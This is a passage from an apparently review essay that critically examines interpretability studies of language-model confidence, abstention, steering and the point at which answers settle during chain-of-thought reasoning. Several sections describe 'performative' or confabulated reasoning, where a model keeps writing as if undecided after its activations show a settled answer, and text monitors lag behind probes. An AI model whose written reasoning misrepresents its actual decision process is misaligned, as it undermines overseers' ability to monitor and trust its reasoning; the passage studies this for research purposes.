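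Phase 3 moved from prediction to intervention. It used Gemma, because steering requires access to the activations. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly with the fifth option available, the team computed a margin,

m = max(C₁, …, C₄) − C_abstain,

which is the probability of its best answer minus the probability of abstaining. From the 75 questions with the highest margins and the 75 with the lowest, they selected 25 each, so that both groups had a similar mix of chosen options. The steering vector was the mean activation of the high-margin group minus that of the low-margin group, at the last token of the prompt. Using only correct answers kept the difference between right and wrong out of the vector. They scaled it to 3% of the usual size of the residual stream and multiplied it by up to 2 in either direction.

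On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. Without steering, it abstained about 28% of the time. These are averages over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes, so the push towards high confidence made Gemma more likely to answer without giving it more knowledge.

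The team then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much two possible mechanisms contributed to the steering effect. Steering might shift probability from abstaining to the real answers, or it might change how Gemma turns a given level of confidence into a decision. The first mechanism accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the second for 26.2%.

The 67% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when C_abstain was higher than the probability of its best answer. The analysis measured the shift in probability as the change in the gap between those two numbers, and that same gap determines whether Gemma abstains. The steering vector also mixes confidence in an answer with readiness to answer at all, because the high-margin group had both more confidence in its best answer (0.64 against 0.29) and a lower probability of abstaining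 (0.12 against 0.27). Kumaran and colleagues deliberately took the vector from Phase 2 to steer the signal in the setting where the model uses it. A vector from Phase 1, where Gemma could not abstain, would have separated the two better.

Phase 4 left the activations alone and changed the rule. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold T, which the team varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose, and its Phase 1 confidence mattered about as much as T did. It did not apply the rule literally. Its even point was roughly

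T = 1.80·C − 97.6,

with both in per cent. With a confidence of 80%, it abstained half the time at an instructed threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained at all under the same instructions, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

Together, the phases give good evidence that these models act on something closely related to confidence. Phase 1 confidence is measured with a prompt that has no abstention option, yet it predicts which questions each model abstains on, both when the model chooses freely and when it follows instructions. Steering along a nearby direction also has a large causal effect.

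The confidence that the models stated in Phase 1 also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even when the analysis included confidence from the output probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right less well than the probability-based measure did. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. Linear probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in the probability-based measure and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The same activations distinguished right from wrong answers poorly (AUROC 0.59), and any information they held about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help to predict abstention. Gemma seems to have acted on its confidence, without more accurate internal information about whether its answer was right.

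### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran and colleagues draw on two accounts of how confidence might arise, both from research on human decisions. In a first-order account, the signal that produces the answer also produces the confidence. A language model's stated confidence would then be a readout of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In a second-order account, the model evaluates its answer using partly different information. Only a second-order system can recognise an answer as doubtful after giving it with high probability.

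Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these accounts in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, again mainly with Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's own earlier answer, a newline, instructions for rating the answer and, finally, "Confidence:". Gemma might compute its confidence only at that final colon, using the question and answer, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later. A transformer's vector for a token cannot draw on later tokens, so a confidence signal at the newline would mean that Gemma had computed its confidence before reaching the request for a rating.

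The first test steered the model with a vector, the difference in mean activations between 25 correct answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers rated "No chance". Adding the vector at the newline raised the stated confidence and subtracting the vector lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same method worked at the final colon in layers 30 to 35, but had no effect at the token just after the newline. The signal therefore affects stated confidence at the newline several layers before it does at the colon.

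For the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original layer 25 activation at the newline alone recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. In an ablation test, they left the answer intact and replaced the newline's activation with an average over confident and unconfident answers, which disrupted some of the ratings but not all. Gemma's rating therefore depends partly on the newline's activation and partly on information that doesn't pass through it.

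An activation at the newline could also affect the rating because it carries the content of the answer. The swap experiment controlled for this by moving newline activations between unrelated questions. Moving an activation from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between answers of similar confidence had much less effect, so the activations carried a level of confidence that still affected the rating when moved to a different question and answer.

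The researchers blocked attention between tokens to trace how information about confidence reaches the final colon of the prompt. In a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Preventing the colon from attending to the newline changed up to 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. Information about confidence thus passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. In the longer original prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. But preventing every later token from attending to the newline changed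 20% of the ratings.

These five methods have different weaknesses, and all of them give evidence of a signal stored just after the answer. Their effects are mostly partial. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route but not the only one, and I think the experiments are stronger evidence that the store exists than that retrieval from it dominates. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, patching and swaps gave similar results, but ablating the newline had no effect. Information about confidence was spread over the reasoning trace and was strongest near its end, so the model could apparently get it from tokens other than the newline.

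Two findings favour a second-order account. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their mean and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and activations at the newline explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and ablation at the token just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. But some of the extra 38% could reflect the topic or how familiar the answer looks, rather than an evaluation of the answer. It could also reflect first-order information that the answer's token probabilities omit, such as how many other answers the model gave a high probability.

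There was no effect just before the answer, but in the abstention study, steering at that position changed the abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points. The results are compatible because the next token in the abstention experiment was the decision itself, whereas here the answer was already in the prompt and the model only had to rate it. A "confidence direction" from one position may therefore control whether a model answers without influencing the confidence it later reports. Anyone who monitors such a direction has to say which of the two it predicts.

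### The gap between accuracy and stated confidence

If a model evaluates its answer richly, the confidence it states should be accurate, but often it is not. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models have good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they report confidence. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe used the activations after a prompt that asked only for the answer to predict how often the model would answer correctly over 50 attempts. Another used the activations after a prompt that asked for a confidence rating and told the model not to solve the problem, and predicted the confidence the model would state. On test questions for Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%.

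Miao and Ungar compared the weights of the two probes by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. It was below 0.04 in every layer. Since two probes might miss a relationship that involves several directions, they also compared sets of ten directions for each property. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets.

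The size of the gap depends, however, on the method used to find the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means, under the prompt that asked only for a rating, the similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence rose to 0.26 in one of the later layers. The tilting of probe weights that Marks and Tegmark described may explain part of the difference. The two directions are at best weakly aligned in this model, but describing them as "at right angles" is too strong.

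The similarity fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that working on a problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The written solution therefore cannot have caused the reversal, though being asked to do both tasks may have.

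The task also differed from Gemma's, since these models predicted their success on problems they had not solved, while Gemma rated an answer that was already written. A model could use accuracy information poorly in advance and still genuinely evaluate the answer afterwards.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied ratings given after the answer, and they looked for the components that make them too high. They used two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a factual question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. As a measure of confidence that they could trace back through the network, they took

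L = mean logit of high ratings − mean logit of low ratings,

where the high ratings were six numbers from 70 to 99 and the low ratings six from 0 to 30. They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the true one and kept the cases in which L dropped sharply. For these cases they estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference.

Removing 3,000 connections from each network, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of L. In Qwen, the most important components were almost all MLPs in layers 24 to 35. In Llama, they were MLPs in the middle and late layers and two attention heads. The important components were largely the same across three different sets of questions.

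These components appear to raise confidence in whatever answer the model itself chose. In a control experiment on Qwen, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with the truth, another wording of the truth, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase of similar length. For example, the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", and the replacements were "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game". L fell by an average of 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively, so true replacements lowered confidence about as much as false ones. The analysis used cases in which a replacement lowered confidence sharply, so the drops are probably larger than in a random sample of wrong answers.

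A model's preference for its own answer looks more like commitment than an estimate of accuracy does. But Zhao and colleagues measured only what the model would report about the answer, not whether it would keep the answer when challenged.

### Correcting reports and correcting answers

Stated confidence is easy to change. Miao and Ungar asked models to rate the same questions under 11 prompts that requested different levels of confidence, then took the difference in activations between high and low ratings within each question. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with this vector moved its average rating on competition maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the direction. To correct the ratings, they set the steering strength separately for each question so that the rating would match the accuracy probe's estimate.

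| Expected calibration error of stated confidence, competition maths | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Here too, the probe was trained on known outcomes, and steering made the model report the probe's estimate. The improvement therefore does not show that the model has begun to use its own information about accuracy.

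Zhao and colleagues instead subtracted the same overconfidence direction from the outputs of the ten most important components on every question. On a trivia set, the calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama and from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen, with smaller improvements on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Lowering all of an overconfident model's ratings can produce such gains without making the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling Llama's reported numbers with a fitted curve gave an even lower error on the trivia set, 0.008. The intervention is therefore useful mainly as causal evidence about the components.

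Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, tried to lower only the unjustified ratings. Qwen3-4B solved maths problems and then stated "yes" or "no" for whether it was confident, and it said "yes" 97.5% of the time. A probe estimated the probability p that a "yes" accompanied a wrong answer. If p was at least 0.5, the method rescaled the output z of each attention head in the next four layers:

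z′ = (1 + (g − 1)·p)·z.

The researchers fitted one number, g, for each head so that wrong answers would get a "no" and right ones would keep their "yes". The model ran unchanged below the 0.5 cutoff.

The method changed 82.2% of the unjustified "yes" ratings to "no" when applied at the last token before the rating, but it also changed 10.8% of the justified ones. AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903, so the method did more than lower every rating. It corrected 63.3% and damaged 5.1% when applied at five earlier tokens together. Adding a fixed vector at the last token corrected only 0.1%. On Gemma3-4B, the method corrected 52.5% and damaged 11.6% at the last token, and it worked much less well at the earlier tokens. The activations of Qwen3-4B therefore held a good deal of information about its errors that its ratings did not reflect, and a probe with access to the right labels could extract it.

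Changing the answers themselves is harder. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got wrong at least once. A probe could weakly distinguish the wrong answers to these questions from other kinds of wrong answer, with an accuracy of 71.6% and an AUROC of 0.672. Always guessing the more common category would have been 66.7% accurate.

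Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model towards the right answer with such directions, on 1,273 questions. None measurably changed accuracy. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is unlikely. Liu's explanation is that the direction for these lapses overlaps heavily with directions the model needs for the task. About 88% of the lapse direction lay along a general direction separating right from wrong attempts, and steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the lapse direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference.

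Probing the activations was still somewhat useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions, better than five measures of uncertainty from the model's output. Steering did not raise test accuracy, but taking the most common answer over ten attempts raised it by 7.4 points. On the questions with lapses, the model usually chose the right answer, so its errors were not firmly held across attempts, although fixed steering could not reverse them.

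### From abstention to commitment

One result from the abstention study supports using confidence as a measure of commitment. Phase 2 reworded the prompt and added an option, which changed the models' preferred answers more often on questions they went on to abstain from. Gemma's preferred answer was the same in both phases on 77.5% of the questions it answered, but on only 66.9% of those it abstained from. The figures were 90.4% and 76.7% for Qwen, and 91.7% and 67.4% for DeepSeek. Since abstention goes with low confidence, answers that a model holds with little confidence may also be easier to change.

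That is still quite different from commitment strength, because a model can abstain even when it would never exchange its answer for another. In Phase 2, nobody presented evidence against the model's choice. The models in these experiments also answered without extended reasoning, so there was no reasoning trace in which the model could settle on an answer.

Models also differ in how confident they must be before they answer. Gemma was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 38% confidence, well below GPT-4o's even point on either estimate. At 50% confidence, Gemma would usually answer and GPT-4o would usually abstain. Phase 4 showed that an instruction can change this decision without changing the confidence measured beforehand. Models may also have a separate threshold for changing an answer under pressure, which training or a prompt could raise without making the model more confident.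 This would produce the pattern of models A and B, where the less confident model is less likely to change its answer.

A direct test would keep the question and answer the same, steer the confidence signal just after the answer, and then present objections of increasing strength. If confidence helps a model keep its answer, increasing the signal should raise the strength of objection needed to change that answer. Steering by the same amount in an unrelated direction should not.

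## When an answer becomes settled during reasoning

To find when an answer settles, let aᵢ be the answer a model would give if someone stopped it after step i of its reasoning trace, and aₙ its answer after the full trace. The settling point is the first step from which the answer stays the same:

s = min { i : aⱼ = aₙ for every j ≥ i }.

Nobody can compute s while the model is still reasoning, because it depends on steps the model has not written yet. During the run, an observer can only predict whether the current answer will last.

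### Three ways to date it

Researchers have used three methods to find when an answer becomes settled. A probe on growing prefixes predicts the final answer from the activations for the first i steps. Forced answering stops the trace after step i and makes the model answer, which gives aᵢ directly. In the third method, a second language model, called a monitor, reads the text of the first i steps and reports which answer the first model has reached, if any.

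Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day: Earth, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn. The results below are invented.

| Step | What the model has just written | Probe's top answer | Forced answer | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | Saturn, 0.45 | Saturn | None |
| 1 | The giant planets spin fastest. | Jupiter, 0.55 | Saturn | None |
| 2 | Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours. | Jupiter, 0.92 | Jupiter | None |
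| 3 | Saturn takes about ten and a half. | Jupiter, 0.95 | Jupiter | None |
| 4 | So Jupiter has the shortest day. | Jupiter, 0.97 | Jupiter | Jupiter |
| 5 | Wait, Mars is much smaller. Could it spin faster? | Jupiter, 0.96 | Jupiter | Jupiter |
| 6 | No, Mars takes over 24 hours. | Jupiter, 0.98 | Jupiter | Jupiter |

Forced answering puts the settling point at step 2. The probe's top answer becomes Jupiter at step 1, but requiring a probability of 0.9 also puts the settling point at step 2. The monitor finds no answer until the model writes its conclusion at step 4. Step 5 reads as if the model is reconsidering, but the answer has not changed since step 2.

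Each method has its own source of error. The point at which the probe marks an answer as settled depends on the chosen threshold and on what the probe learned in training. Forced answering produces an answer even when the model would have kept deliberating, and with four options a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time. The monitor detects when the model states an answer, which may be long after the answer has settled.

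### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied all three methods to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Reasoning models are trained to write a long trace before they answer. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer. Every question has four options.

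Boppana and colleagues first tried a linear probe that read one token at a time. It predicted R1's final answer on MMLU with an accuracy of only 31.85%, averaged over all positions in the trace. A probe with attention pooling over the tokens so far reached 87.98%. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, so the probe was not solving the task by itself. They conclude that the answer is readable only at particular tokens, which a probe has to find. They trained the probes on randomly chosen prefixes so that they would work at any point in the trace, and applied the MMLU probes to GPQA-Diamond without retraining.

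The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to infer the answer from the text alone, without solving the question, and to return "N/A" when in doubt.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three improved gradually and at similar rates. To put a number on this, the researchers fitted smooth curves to accuracy over the course of the trace and took the average difference between the slopes:

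gap = mean of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

| | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if undecided even though its activations already indicate a confident answer. By their measure, R1's traces are largely performative on MMLU and genuine on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS shows the same difference between the two benchmarks, but it is much smaller.

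The measure that gave 0.012 compares slopes, so a monitor that trailed the probe by a constant amount would score zero. At the start of reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the probe or forced answering (or both) already matched R1's final answer on about 60% of the questions. R1 may therefore have settled on many of those answers early, even though the three curves rose together.

The gap on MMLU also depends on the monitor's instructions. R1 answers most of these questions correctly, so a monitor allowed to solve them could often have predicted R1's final answer from the question alone. The gap therefore shows that R1's answer can be read from its activations before R1 states it, but not that the activations contain information a capable reader could not work out.

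The probes' average accuracy on MMLU was also higher for larger models. It was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88% for R1 itself. This fits the contrast between the two sets of questions, because a smaller model can recall fewer answers immediately and has to work out more of them in the trace.

### Backtracking and stopping early

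If a model has already settled on an answer, a later "wait, let me reconsider" might not reflect any real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark each step where R1 corrected itself, questioned its reasoning or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. The marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

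These turns are therefore a weak sign of real uncertainty, since they were still about half as common in the most confident traces. They also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond and changed with the length of the window or the size of shift that counted as large.

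One of their examples shows that a probe can be confident before the model's answer is settled. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1's reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's top answer changed. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% would have returned the Python 2 answer, which R1 later rejected.

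On average, though, stopping early reduces accuracy only slightly. When the researchers ended R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.) But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. These results are therefore good evidence that the rule saves tokens with little loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence that each answer had settled when the reasoning was stopped.

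### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to study how suddenly answers settle. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of competition maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence, added the marker that ends the model's reasoning and a phrase asking for the final answer, and recorded the answer and its probability pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in that probability:

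i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence that the change is sudden. Defining the boundary as the largest rise does not show this by itself, because every trace has one. In all three models, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels, and the forced answer almost always matched the final answer. Gemma usually reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

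For these figures, Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5. This removes many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers. It may also explain why Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on task difficulty.

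Before the boundary, models often held other answers with some confidence. Traces from gpt-oss-20b that contained a temporary answer were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final one (688 tokens versus 306). Separate runs on the same problem also tended to pass through the same temporary answers. So the early part of these traces seems to contain a real search.

To test the later part, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from a 2025 maths competition by up to 5 each. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when 20% of the numbers were changed after the boundary, and in 61% when 20% were changed before it. The comparison is biased towards a higher rate for the later changes, because those runs still included the whole intact trace up to the boundary, while the runs with earlier changes stopped at the boundary and gave the model only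 the partly altered trace.

When the researchers changed half of the later numbers, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs. Corrupted reasoning could still overturn an answer that the model's own reasoning had stopped changing.

Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. Boppana and colleagues had found fewer second thoughts in confident traces, but they compared different traces rather than two parts of the same trace. Both findings can be true if some questions prompt a lot of hedging that continues after the answer settles.

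The study's probes come closer than Boppana's to measuring settledness itself. At the end of each sentence, they predict whether the model has no clear answer, a temporary answer or its final answer, with forced answering supplying the training labels. Two "final" predictions in a row end the reasoning. After training on one set of maths problems, the probes gave these results on new problems from the same set:

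| | Stopped at or soon after the boundary | Stopped too early | Never detected it | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 48% |

The paper's headline saving of up to 55% thus comes from Gemma, whose probe was the least reliable of the three on these problems. Across the other datasets, Qwen3-14B's savings also reached 55%, ranging upward from 13%, and its rate of stopping too early ranged from 0% to 21%. For gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the first "final" prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while waiting for five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%.

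### Answers available before reasoning

Some answers may settle before the trace begins, as many of the forecasts studied by Sarfati and colleagues did. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms in sentences, the plausibility of statements about sport, the acceptability of social behaviour, and simple logical deductions. The researchers took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers at the last token before reasoning, and used it to predict the model's answer after reasoning.

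They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and changed the reasoning behind them. In one test they replaced the reasoning trace with an ellipsis, and in the other they edited it to imply the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
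| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes predicted answers almost perfectly for both anachronisms and social behaviour, but misleading reasoning overturned most of the answers about anachronisms and far fewer of those about social behaviour. A probe can therefore predict an answer before reasoning starts even when that answer is easy to change. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly". A probe trained to predict the final answer may therefore not measure how firmly the model is committed to it.

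On logical deduction, the probes predicted the answers poorly, yet forcing the models to answer without the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers. The models could evidently work out many of these answers within a few tokens when forced to, even though a linear probe could not decode them beforehand.

To test whether the direction influences the answer, the researchers added multiples of it at every token the model generated. As a baseline, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than the random vectors did in every case. An abstract of the work under another title, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that steering changed the answer in over 50% of cases. But a model that had broken down and was guessing would also change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions, and the random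 vectors often changed about that many at high strengths. The margin over the baseline is therefore more informative than the 50% figure.

In some steered traces, the model invented support for the new answer, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it drew a conclusion that did not follow from correct premises. Cox and colleagues take the coherent inventions as evidence that steering changed the answer without wrecking the model's reasoning. But when they had another model classify 200 steered traces, it judged that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, so steering did damage the reasoning in many cases.

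Steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it could have favoured the word "yes" directly, without changing an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have edited a commitment made before reasoning. When they repeated the work on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probes did well only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did.

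### Matching activations to the text, step by step

The broadest survey of the mismatch between activations and text, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. They counted a model as internally committed at any step where the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text by that step. The two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter relative of R1 on a harder version of MMLU.

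Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. They classed 58.0% as "confabulated" steps, in which the model kept writing while the probability of the answer barely moved. Replacing these steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged. This supports the finding by Scalena and colleagues that much late reasoning has little effect on the answer.

The 61.9% is a poor estimate of how often models settle early, because both indicators track the correct answer rather than the model's own. In the planet example, a model that settled firmly on Saturn at step 1 and never mentioned Jupiter would count as uncommitted throughout, and its text would count as not having arrived, so every step would be a match. If a model began by listing all four planets, its text would count as having arrived at Jupiter immediately, and every step would be a mismatch while the model remained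 undecided. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from text that mentions an answer before the model has adopted it.

Li and colleagues also appear to disagree with Boppana and colleagues about when traces are misleading. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, whereas Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps on questions that needed little reasoning. Their different definitions could explain this, since one study predicts the model's own answer and the other tracks the correct one.

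### Answers computed along the way

In arithmetic, the model often has no answer until it writes out the steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the model has to find B before A. They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer, and excluded from training every sum that appeared in the test problems.

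On problems of this form, the best probe on any token of the question predicted A with 17.8% to 26.0% accuracy across nine models. All answers are single digits, so random guessing would give 10%. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to between 93% and 100%, first for B, when the model worked out B, and later for A. Reordering the equations so that the model could compute each value as it read them made little difference. When the problem included an extra variable that the answer did not require, the best probe for that variable never exceeded 44% accuracy, so the models seem not to have computed it.

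Patching gave similar results. The researchers took activations from a problem with a different answer and copied them into the run, one equation and four layers at a time. This often changed the final answer to that of the other problem when they copied the activations into the written reasoning, but had little effect when they copied them into the question. However, they kept the wording of the reasoning fixed, so the model could still read the steps leading to the original answer just before it answered. The test shows that the model relies on its written reasoning when it has some, but is weaker evidence about what the model could do without it.

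These results are consistent with the finding that some answers are available in advance. Cox and colleagues' probes were also weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. When an answer becomes settled appears to depend on whether the model can recall or quickly infer it, or has to build it from intermediate results.

Activations in a reasoning trace can also contain enough information to produce an answer that the model does not go on to give. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests this on 25 tasks with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers saved the activation at each token of a trace, then copied each one separately over the last activation of a prompt that asked the same model to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the copied activations led to the right answer in one model and 28% in the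 other.

For each question, they then built a direction from the mean activation of the successful tokens, c⁺, and that of the unsuccessful ones, c⁻:

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻.

Rotating the activation at the end of the direct prompt onto this direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The models scored 69% and 77% with full reasoning. The method also produced the right answer to most of the questions the models got wrong both with and without reasoning.

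The experiment shows that a trace can contain activations sufficient to produce one answer while the model is reasoning toward another. It does not establish that the models had settled on the right answers without stating them. The researchers used the answer key to decide which activations were successful, and on a yes-or-no question the resulting direction may contain little more than "yes". A direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement over the direct prompt.

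### The next word or the final answer

In all the probing results so far, the probe may be detecting the word the model is about to write, such as "Saturn" at step 3 of the planet example, rather than a decision.

Han and colleagues tested this by training two probes of the same kind on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and the other to predict its final answer. In their synthetic puzzles, every candidate appears once in the question and plays the same role, so the wording doesn't identify the answer. They took correct runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, and read the activation at the token just before the wrong name, so the next name and the final answer always differed.

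The two probes need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1 time in K. The next name is never the right answer, so a probe could learn to exclude that one and succeed 1 time in K − 1. The measure of interest is the difference between the two margins over chance:

gap = [accuracy for next name − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for final answer − 1/K],

with the chance terms averaged over puzzles.

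In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted the next name with 0.966 accuracy, against a chance level of 0.234. It predicted the final answer with 0.221 accuracy, against 0.186, which was too close to chance to count as a detection. The gap was 0.696. In Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 0.867 and 0.240, and the gap was 0.575. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 0.393 four tokens before that point and 0.857 one token before.

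A weak probe might have missed the final answer. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe scored 0.975 with the full signal and 0.317 with a tenth of that signal. The probe could therefore detect a fairly faint signal of that form, though the model might represent its answer in some other way.

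The same paper provides the strongest evidence against generalising from these puzzles. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled on MMLU questions and used an attention probe over the whole trace so far, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They again looked only at positions where the next option the model named was not its final answer. This time the final answer was much easier to read. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 0.230. At positions before the model had named any option, the final-answer probe still beat its baseline by 0.402.

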